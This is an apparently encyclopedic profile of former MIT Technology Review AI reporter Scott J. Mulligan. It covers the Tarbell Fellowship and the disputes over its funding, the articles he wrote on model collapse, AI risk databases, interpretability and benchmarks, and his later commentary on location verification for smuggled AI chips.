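# Scott J. Mulligan, former AI reporter at MIT Technology Review

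## What biographical notices and fellowship documents say

Scott J. Mulligan is an early-stage investor and former journalist who reported on artificial intelligence (AI) for MIT Technology Review in 2024. Mulligan got the job through the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme that trains journalists to cover AI and pays for their placement in a newsroom. Little about Mulligan's life is public, and the fellowship's documents are the main evidence of how a reporter in Mulligan's position came to cover AI, and on what terms.

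MIT Technology Review began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1899 and describes itself in *Our mission* as an independent media company. It covered AI as a separate beat well before Mulligan arrived. A staff list from Gideon Lichfield's time as editor in chief includes a senior editor and a senior reporter for AI.

The public chronology is short:

- July 2024: Mulligan's earliest known byline at the magazine.
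- Late 2024: the last known byline there.
- 19 May 2025: an article on AI chip smuggling in AI Frontiers, an online publication about AI.

The only substantial biographical notice is the author note at AI Frontiers. In two sentences, *Scott J Mulligan* lists Mulligan's present job at the investment firm Rainfall Ventures and former job as an AI reporter at MIT Technology Review "through the Tarbell Fellowship". It gives no dates for the placement. A search for the magazine's author page, Tarbell's page on its 2024 fellows and Mulligan's public professional profiles found nothing on Mulligan's education, earlier journalism posts or any narrower beat within AI.

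Given the dates of the articles, Tarbell's 2024 round is by far the most likely one for Mulligan. That year's host newsrooms included MIT Technology Review, TIME, The Information, Lawfare, Euractiv and Ars Technica.

### The fellowship in 2024

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 and still runs it. The call for the 2024 round, *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (2023), went up on 28 September 2023 under the username Cillian_, with a deadline of 5 November. Applicants filled in a form that took about an hour and sent a CV, short essays on why they suited the programme, and one to three writing samples of 500 to 2,000 words each.

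Tarbell wanted people who already knew a lot about AI and might become exceptional journalists. It expected many of them to come from technology journalism, machine learning research or AI governance. Newsroom experience, including at a student paper, was welcome but not required, and Tarbell valued potential over experience. A place in the 2024 round is therefore not evidence that Mulligan had worked as a journalist before.

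Tarbell chose seven fellows from more than 950 applications for its first round in 2023. When the 2024 call for applications appeared, three of them were at TIME, one was at Coda, and another was freelancing with the New Yorker.

Before joining a newsroom, fellows took an eight-week remote course on the technical basics of AI and its governance, at roughly ten hours a week. They also spent two weeks at a journalism summit in Oxford at the beginning of the fellowship, with speakers, workshops and networking events there and in London. Tarbell paid for travel and accommodation.

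Fellows then spent nine months covering AI at a major newsroom. Tarbell undertook to match each fellow with an outlet, though the details varied by outlet. Each fellow received a stipend of up to $50,000 for the length of the placement, so the host did not have to fund the post itself. In *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, Tarbell expected most stipends to fall between $35,000 and $50,000, depending on location and personal circumstances.

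The fellowship year was to run from March 2024 to March 2025, "with some flexibility". Eight weeks of coursework from March would have put fellows in their newsrooms around May or June. A first byline in July fits that schedule well, but no document gives the day Mulligan started or left.

The fellowship also did not commit anyone to journalism afterwards. In a 2025 appeal for donations, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell reported that 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had stayed at their host newsroom with another year of Tarbell money, or had taken work outside journalism. By these figures, a former fellow who turns to investing is not very unusual.

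### What later rounds changed

Tarbell has revised the programme several times since, so the current terms are a poor guide to Mulligan's. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* made the first big changes, moving the start to June, lengthening the course to ten weeks and cutting the summit to one. It also advertised extensions of up to 24 months, which the 2024 call did not offer. Pay rose sharply only after that. For the 2026 round, Tarbell offered $60,000 to $80,000 to early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 to a new category of senior fellows with at least five years' experience, as Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page now lists still higher pay and asks for seven years' experience from senior fellows.

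| Round | Dates | Course | Summit | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | March 2024 to March 2025 | 8 weeks, about 10 hours a week | 2 weeks, Oxford | $35,000–$50,000 | *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* |
| 2025 | June 2025 to June 2026 | 10 weeks | 1 week, San Francisco | Up to $50,000 | *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* |
| 2026 | June 2026 to May 2027 | 10 weeks | 1 week, San Francisco Bay Area | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 | Roush |
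| 2027–28 | June 2027 to May 2028 | June to August, full-time | 1 week | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 | Tarbell Center |

Only the nine-month placement has stayed the same throughout. Selection has become longer and more formal. Candidates for 2027–28 apply by 22 November 2026, take a work test over the winter, and then interview first with Tarbell and later with the newsrooms. Tarbell names the fellows in late March. There is no record of whether the newsrooms interviewed candidates in Mulligan's year.

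### Who pays for Tarbell

Tarbell received about $26.0 million between 2022 and 2026, according to Trace's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a public database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supplied $23.1 million of that, or 89%. It manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8%, and the EA (effective altruism) Infrastructure Fund gave about 2%. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger.

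Those totals run to September 2026 and include years when Tarbell was much larger than in 2024. The record for 2024, Mulligan's year, is less complete. The Civic Tech Field Guide's listing, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, shows 2024 gifts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (through which Tallinn gives), the Future of Life Institute, ACX Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and one individual donor. It also includes Coefficient Giving, but without a year. Nothing connects a particular grant to Mulligan's stipend.

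Open Philanthropy recommended an early grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, an organisation Crosson had co-founded, to support the fellowship, cover general costs and let one of the fellows at the time stay on longer. The foundation filed the grant under its work to grow the community of people "focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", which suggests that its interest in the fellowship went beyond supporting journalism.

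Tarbell has since become a sizeable grant-maker itself. In October 2026 it announced a programme to give at least $10 million to newsrooms, media ventures and reporting series by the end of 2027, according to Roush (2026), *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*.

### Editorial independence and its critics

Tarbell promises to keep out of the stories its fellows write. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, its profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, includes a commitment to editorial independence, and Crosson has repeated that commitment whenever a reporter has asked. Public challenges to the promise began in late 2025, about a year after Mulligan's last known byline at the magazine.

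The best-known dispute began at NBC News, where a Tarbell fellow had written about legal threats from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, against non-profits critical of it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by Semafor, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the source of the writer's pay, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, was both a Tarbell donor and one of the groups in the story. After the complaint, NBC added a disclosure to the article.

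The link was indirect. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), its $150,000 grant was for a Tarbell programme separate from the fellowship, one that pays established journalists for individual pieces of reporting. But money for one programme can free up money for another, and NBC's readers had a fair claim to know of the connection from the start.

Crosson answered that a "strict firewall" separates Tarbell's funding from the fellows' work, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to the host publication's editors, but none of them would discuss the arrangement on the record. Tani wrote that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of OpenAI's rival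 Anthropic, but that with trust in the media so low, editors might be wary of reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor itself had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier that year and ended the agreement within weeks, before publishing any of the fellow's work.

The conservative Washington Examiner looked more systematically for a slant in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It went through articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent subjects, along with deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. It also found a handful of favourable stories. But the Examiner had no comparison group. AI reporters with no tie to Tarbell also write about regulation and deepfakes, and without a count of their articles, the frequency of these subjects among fellows proves little. Tarbell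 replied that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy. On its website, it said it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

The critics' better argument is about selection. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan attack from 2026, concedes that nobody has produced orders from Tarbell to a reporter, but argues that whoever decides which reporters get money has exercised editorial power before anyone writes a word. The argument is based mainly on Tarbell's reporting grants, for which a panel scores the pitches and Tarbell's staff settle disagreements. It also applies to fellowships, because a newsroom that takes a fellow chooses from people Tarbell has already picked.

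Tarbell's recruitment language lends this some support, including in the year that matters for Mulligan. The 2024 call presented journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It described a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI" and win attention for particular policy proposals and safety standards. A year later, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* described the ideal applicant as someone "concerned about the potential risks" of the technology. This language suggests that applicants' outlook mattered in selection. But the 2024 call also required fellows to pursue the truth of a story when it went against what they already believed, and the host's editors still had to accept the copy. Such a programme probably has more influence over which subjects get a reporter than over what any one article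 concludes.

There is one favourable account of the quality of the fellows' work, though not a disinterested one. It comes from Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in 2025. He wrote on Manifund that the fellows who had interviewed him, whom he did not name, had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the journalists he usually dealt with.

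None of this criticism concerned Mulligan directly. The NBC dispute was about another fellow's article, and the Washington Examiner looked only at the 2025 group, which had 16 members compared with seven in 2024. The closest connection is in The Dossier, which lists MIT Technology Review among the newsrooms that have hosted fellows.

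## What Mulligan reported at MIT Technology Review

Mulligan's byline appeared on at least seven pieces between July and November 2024, and Mulligan probably wrote an eighth. Most are news reports that explain one new paper or product to general readers and quote someone not involved in the work. Mulligan seldom gives an opinion in them, so most of the opinions come from the researchers and officials quoted.

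### Models trained on their own output

Mulligan's earliest known article for the magazine, *AI trained on AI garbage spits out AI garbage*, came out on 24 July 2024, the same day as the Nature study it covers. In the study, Ilia Shumailov, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues investigated model collapse, in which models lose quality when trained over several generations on the output of earlier models. The finding matters in practice because developers take much of their training text from the web, where AI writes a growing share of the pages. The daily newsletter NextDraft quoted the article that same day in *Garbage in, Garbage Out*.

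Shumailov's team took a small language model, OPT-125m, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The team then had the model write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for nine generations. By the ninth, the output was nonsense, according to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the last model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

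The researchers tracked the decline with perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely words. In models trained only on earlier models' output, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28.

Sampling explains much of this. Each model learns from a limited sample of the text the previous one could have produced, and that sample often lacks rare facts and turns of phrase. The model cannot learn what is missing, so the loss builds up over generations. When the team kept 10% of the original Wikipedia data in the training set at every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

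Mulligan's outside critic was Matthias Gerstgrasser, an AI researcher at Stanford who had written a different paper on model collapse. He said that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing it, causes no major issues. His paper shows why in the simple case of linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data). Each round of replacement adds the same amount of error, so after *n* rounds the error is *n* times that of the first round. If all the earlier data stays in the training data, round *k* adds only 1/*k*² as much, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first round.

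The headline therefore makes a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. Developers usually keep their old human-written text, so Gerstgrasser's case is closer to normal practice than nine rounds of full replacement. Shumailov himself told Mulligan that existing models would not simply collapse, though their improvement might slow.

Later theory weakened this reassurance. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser's result that the error stays within a limit, since it can do so and still stop falling.

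Evidence from products in use is much weaker. In May 2025, a columnist quoted on Slashdot blamed model collapse for the wrong company financial figures that AI search engines kept returning. But the answers were right when the columnist asked only for official filings. This suggests that the errors came from bad web pages, and it is little evidence that the models were damaged.

### A list of more than 700 risks

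On 14 August 2024, Mulligan published *A new public database lists all the ways AI could go wrong*, about the AI Risk Repository. The FutureTech group at MIT had compiled the repository from existing papers and classifications, trying to collect every AI risk that researchers had described. Mulligan reported that it contained over 700 risks, and MIT Sloan gave the exact figure of 777.

The repository sorts risks into seven domains:

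- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Each domain has narrower categories. Under malicious use, for example, MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* includes fraud, plagiarism in research, humiliating sexual imagery, and cyberweapon development.

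Mulligan misread the database when he reported that only 10% of the risks had been spotted before deployment. Its timing category records whether a risk arises before or after a model's release, not when anyone noticed it. The compilers put about 10% of the risks before deployment, which is the figure Mulligan used, and about 65% after it. They could not clearly assign the remaining quarter to either stage. The figures support the advice Mulligan drew from them, that auditors and developers should keep checking models after launch, but they are not evidence that testing before launch misses nine in ten risks.

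The compilers chose not to rank the risks by danger because they wanted a neutral record of what others had written. Mulligan commented that this left readers unsure which risks to worry about most, and that the question was harder because the most advanced systems are so poorly understood. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford who was not involved, praised the list as thorough but said the main problem was no longer making people aware of the risks but the harder task of working out what to do about them.

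The team did plan to have outside experts rank the risks, and then to compare the ranking with AI companies' public documents, according to Kobie in *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. In 2025 the team also published a companion database of 831 measures against AI risks, which is closer to what Reuel wanted. The list of risks has more than doubled. It had 1,725 entries by mid-2026, according to akesha in *1,725 Ways AI Could Go Wrong*.

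### Games, Congress and children

Mulligan wrote about video games at least twice. The first known piece was about a generative AI system from Roblox, an online platform where people build games and play one another's. The system was meant to make new game worlds easier to create by building 3D environments. The magazine's Italian edition published the story on 6 September 2024 as *Roblox lancia un’IA generativa che costruisce ambienti 3D in un attimo* (Mulligan, 2024).

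The second was an issue of The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, about AI and overwork in game development. The industry calls long stretches of overtime before a deadline "crunch". Faster tools may not reduce it, because a studio can use the hours it saves to make a bigger game or release it earlier, leaving its staff working as late as before.

Game companies have since taken different approaches to generative AI. In February 2026 Roblox launched a new AI creation tool and promised it would generate full scenes, so the complete version was apparently still unreleased 17 months after Mulligan's story. A few days earlier, the head of Take-Two had confirmed that its studio Rockstar was not using generative AI to build Grand Theft Auto 6, according to Maldonado (2026), in *Roblox launches new AI game creation tools and promises full scene generation*.

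Mulligan probably wrote a September 2024 survey of AI legislation in the US Congress, though this is unconfirmed because GovTech's reprint, *More Than 120 AI Bills Currently Processing in Congress*, does not name an author. The article used a tracker kept by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Democrats had sponsored two-thirds of the bills. Science, technology and communications made up 28% of the topics and commerce 22%, compared with 2% for labour and employment and 1% for civil rights and minority issues.

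Most of the bills were not going to become law, so the article focused on those that had cleared a committee. The Senate Commerce Committee had passed five at the end of July, and the House science committee had passed nine on 11 September. Many of them provided only for voluntary guidance. Heather Vaughan, the House committee's communications director, said that Republicans mostly do not vote for mandates and that the committee had heard worries about stifling innovation. When the magazine asked who had raised those worries, the answer was unidentified "third parties".

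Several people in the article thought voluntary rules were too weak. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that lobbyists who cannot openly oppose a bill try to make compliance optional. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, cited a promise to develop "state-of-the-art watermarking technology", which requires little because no one has defined state of the art. Representative Haley Stevens, a Democrat, wanted "aggressive rules of the road" but shared Republicans' concern about slowing down, worrying that China could get ahead.

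The article correctly identified deepfakes as an issue on which the two parties might agree. Congress later passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, as Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* explains.

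Mulligan's last known piece before November 2024 was a lighter one, *Kids are learning how to make their own little language models*. It appeared on 25 October, according to *Teaching kids how to make their own little language models* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna. The article covered Little Language Models, an application made by Manuj and Shruti Dhariwal, two doctoral researchers at the MIT Media Lab. Children use it to build small versions of AI models and learn how the large ones work. Mulligan clearly liked this approach, which he contrasted with "droning on" about the concepts in a lecture.

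### Looking inside a language model

In November 2024 Mulligan wrote about a more technical subject, mechanistic interpretability, in *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"*. This research tries to work out what computations happen inside a neural network. That July, Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for studying its openly available Gemma 2 models.

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as the text passes through its layers. Single numbers in these lists are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the activations into features that people can often recognise as concepts. It works in three steps:

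1. An encoder converts the list of activations into a much longer list of possible features. In the smallest Gemma Scope version, 2,304 activations become about 16,000 features.
2. A threshold sets most of those features to zero, so that only a few dozen or so remain active for any piece of text.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that are left.

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty for each active feature. Researchers do not specify which concepts the features should represent, so they work out what a feature stands for after training, by looking at the texts that activate it. Mulligan's example was a prompt about a chihuahua, which activates a feature for dogs. If researchers turn that feature up far enough, the model mentions dogs in an answer about American presidents.

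An autoencoder's size is hard to choose, because with too few features a single feature may cover several concepts, and with too many a familiar concept is split among several features. DeepMind trained autoencoders of several sizes and left other researchers to compare them.

The article's best example was that some language models wrongly said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the question activated parts of a model associated with Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. Verse 11 comes after verse 8 in a Bible chapter, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in a calendar, so either association could lead to the wrong answer. When the researchers turned those activations down, the model answered correctly.

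That intervention is better evidence than the association alone, because changing the activations changed the answer, but it does not rule out other causes of the error. The example also did not come from Gemma Scope, the tool in the headline. Transluce examined individual neurons in one of Meta's Llama models without a sparse autoencoder, so its result supports interpretability research in general more than it supports Gemma Scope.

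Johnny Lin, the founder of the website Neuronpedia, which hosts a public demonstration of Gemma Scope, told Mulligan that steering a model by adjusting its features did not yet work well. For instance, an attempt to make a model less violent could also erase its knowledge of martial arts. Mulligan made a similar point about knowledge of bomb-making, which is probably spread through many parts of a model and tied up with ordinary chemistry.

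Lin's caution has held up. In March 2025 DeepMind's own interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and said it would give them less priority. It did not abandon them, and Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also adds tools called transcoders, which approximate the computation a layer performs, while an autoencoder describes only the activations at one point.

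### The trouble with benchmarks

Reuel was also the lead author of the study Mulligan covered in *The way we measure progress in AI is terrible* in late November 2024. A benchmark is a fixed test used to score and compare AI models. For a project called BetterBench, Reuel and her colleagues rated 24 well-known benchmarks against 46 criteria, such as whether the designers had consulted experts and whether outsiders could run the test again. Many did badly on basic points. Some had no public code, some had code that no longer worked, and most did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant.

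Another problem was saturation, which happens when models score so high on a benchmark that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Mulligan's example was an invented test of simple mathematics on which three generations of a model score 20%, 90% and 93%. The small last gain shows only that the test has become too easy, though it may look like a slowdown in AI progress. The third generation still makes 30% fewer errors than the second, seven per hundred questions instead of ten. A few faulty questions could hide a difference of that size.

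Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, rejected the BetterBench ratings. He had an obvious interest, having helped create MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that came last. But he had also worked on some of the benchmarks near the top, and he told Mulligan that the ones rated lower were better. His objection has some merit, because BetterBench mostly rates how carefully people built and documented a test, and a well-documented test can still be a poor guide to ability. But a separate review estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors, which better procedures should catch.

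Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research agreed that the criteria were useful but thought they left out the most important question, whether a benchmark measures the right thing. A test that measured the wrong thing could meet every criterion and still be terrible. Mulligan may well have been one of the unnamed Tarbell fellows whom Hobbhahn praised in 2025.

These flaws matter more when governments rely on the scores. Mulligan pointed to the European Union's AI Act, under which benchmarks can help decide whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and must meet stricter requirements. The article said the Act would go into force in August 2025. According to its official text, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the rules Mulligan was discussing, those for general-purpose models, applied from 2 August 2025.

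Mulligan gave FrontierMath as an example of a better test. It is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI wrote with about 60 mathematicians. At the time, the best models solved under 2% of them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, guessed that a model would pass 80% in about four years.

The four-year guess looks cautious, since scores rose from 2% to about 40% in 13 months. In December 2024, less than a month after the article, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model, though Epoch measured only about 10% when it tested the released version the following April. A year after the o3 announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of the problems in the benchmark's three main tiers. I found no score from 2026.

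FrontierMath had a weakness of its own that was not public when Mulligan wrote. OpenAI, whose models were tested on the benchmark, had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material. Even with that agreement, the expert advice that went into the problems could not make up for OpenAI's advance access to them.

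## Writing and work after the magazine

AI Frontiers published Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* on 19 May 2025, about six months after Mulligan's last known article for MIT Technology Review. The piece, labelled "Guest Commentary", is about technical checks that show where someone is using an exported AI chip. Neither the article nor Mulligan's author page at AI Frontiers names the publication's owner or funders.

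### The smuggling problem

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, to keep a technological lead and limit military uses of AI. The controls cover specialised chips such as the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, but not ordinary gaming chips.

Smugglers often buy chips through a shell company in a country outside the controls, then move them to China or another restricted country. Mulligan cited a New York Times report that a market vendor in Shenzhen had arranged a shipment worth more than $100 million. He also cited a Bloomberg report on a deal that sent over 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months.

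Nobody knows how large the trade is. The article cited an estimate from a forthcoming report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but the plausible range ran from tens of thousands to a million. Even the low end would be significant, since the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had 10,000 Nvidia chips and outside estimates of its stock were around 50,000. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, now gives a figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, which is well within the earlier range.

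Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Mulligan that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, had no reliable way to know where a chip went after its first sale abroad. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced on 9 May 2025, was meant to fix this by requiring "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips". Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House six days later.

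### How a location check works

Cotton's bill did not prescribe a method. Satellite positioning is a poor choice, because people can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them. Mulligan described a system that times messages instead, the approach that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also found most promising. It would work roughly like this:

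1. An operator sets up or rents "landmark" servers in data centres at known places around the world.
2. A landmark sends a message to the chip.
3. The chip replies, using a secret key stored inside it to prove its identity.
4. The landmark measures the time the exchange took and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

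The maximum distance to the chip in the fourth step is *ct*/2, where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The real distance is usually shorter because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely take a straight route.

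This makes some kinds of cheating hard. The owner of a smuggled chip can make it seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer, because no message can travel faster than light. Mulligan noted that a long delay would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, possibly the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a warning. The delay would not prove cheating, because an overloaded network also slows replies.

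The secret key is a more serious weakness. Anyone who extracted it could install it in a machine near the landmark and have that machine answer for a chip in China. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is tiny and difficult to remove. Mulligan added that someone with specialised tools and enough at stake might still try. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the same difficulty in knowing whether a reply is genuine.

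Supporters answer that a check does not have to be unbreakable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is good if an attacker must extract each key separately, but much weaker if the chips share a software flaw, because one attack could then work on all of them.

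Even a perfect check would show only a chip's rough location, enough to tell whether it was still in the country that had bought it. The check would reveal nothing about the customer's work, which Burga offered as a reassurance about privacy. But this also means a Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, and the chips would pass every check. The article did not discuss remote use, which has since become one of Washington's main concerns.

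### Objections and replies

Critics compared location checks with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for a back door into encrypted communications. Supporters replied that ordinary products such as iPhones already report their location, and that owners can disable a stolen one remotely. Mentioning remote disabling may not have helped their case. In August 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them.

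A timing check has no such switch. Nvidia's objection applies better to "geofencing", in which a chip stops working or slows down outside an approved area. Mulligan mentioned geofencing only as a possible addition that might need bigger changes to the chips to be secure.

Cost seemed a smaller obstacle. The chips already had the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would need only to update their firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, did not expect that to be much work. Earlier research suggested that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and operators could rent them from cloud companies. Nvidia had acknowledged that it could develop a way for chips to report limited information, including their location.

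Chip companies also worried that export restrictions would let Chinese producers such as Huawei take over foreign markets. Mulligan responded that checks might make it easier to approve sales to "swing states", countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, by reducing the fear that buyers there would pass the chips on.

Mulligan's answer to the objection about enforcement was the least satisfying. A suspicious reading is useful only if someone investigates it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was badly short of money. He argued that the shortage was partly a reason in favour of the checks, since they would help a small staff decide where to look first.

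Mulligan cautiously favoured location verification, concluding that it would not end smuggling but could be "an effective tool" and a way to learn more about a hidden trade. This is a more open opinion than Mulligan usually gave in the magazine. It rests on a narrow set of interviews, as Burga and Petrie both thought the idea workable and the article names no opponent. The article does not mention that Petrie's employer has given money to Tarbell, though nothing suggests that the funding affected what Mulligan wrote.

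### The bill since 2025

The Chip Security Act is now close to becoming law, though in a looser form. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gave the result as 42–0. The week before the vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

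The committee's version no longer requires location verification. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to require one. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection. She is right about scheduled inspections, but the word "periodic" also allows the department to order surprise ones.

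The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's original House sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) covers the interview. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, but his account fits Petrie's estimate and what Nvidia had acknowledged by the time of Mulligan's article.

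On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final package, so the requirement was not law.

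### What Nvidia and the government have done

Nvidia built a location tool before Congress required one. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as "opt-in" and installed by the customer. According to TechRound, the tool can time messages between a customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, much like the system in Mulligan's article. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

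The tool is voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out at the time that smugglers need not install it. Nvidia supports the software on three generations of chips, but cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine is available only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, the example in Mulligan's article, belongs to the oldest generation, Hopper, and so lacks this proof.

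On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the tool's records in its audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, about the same as the article's estimate of the number smuggled in a year. The requirement would apply only to companies that rent out chips, so a shell company could still buy them without using the tool. Nvidia says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some of these buyers.

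Nvidia has also changed its account of chip smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* found that open sales of H100s in Shenzhen contradicted this. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported.

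The government took up location checks soon after Mulligan's article. In 2025, White House science director Michael Kratsios said officials were considering tracking technology in advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. The administration's AI Action Plan also called for work on the idea.

The bureau's most concrete recent step dealt with remote use instead. On 16 November 2026, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that a new interim Commerce Department rule requires companies to have a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. The bureau wants to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in other countries.

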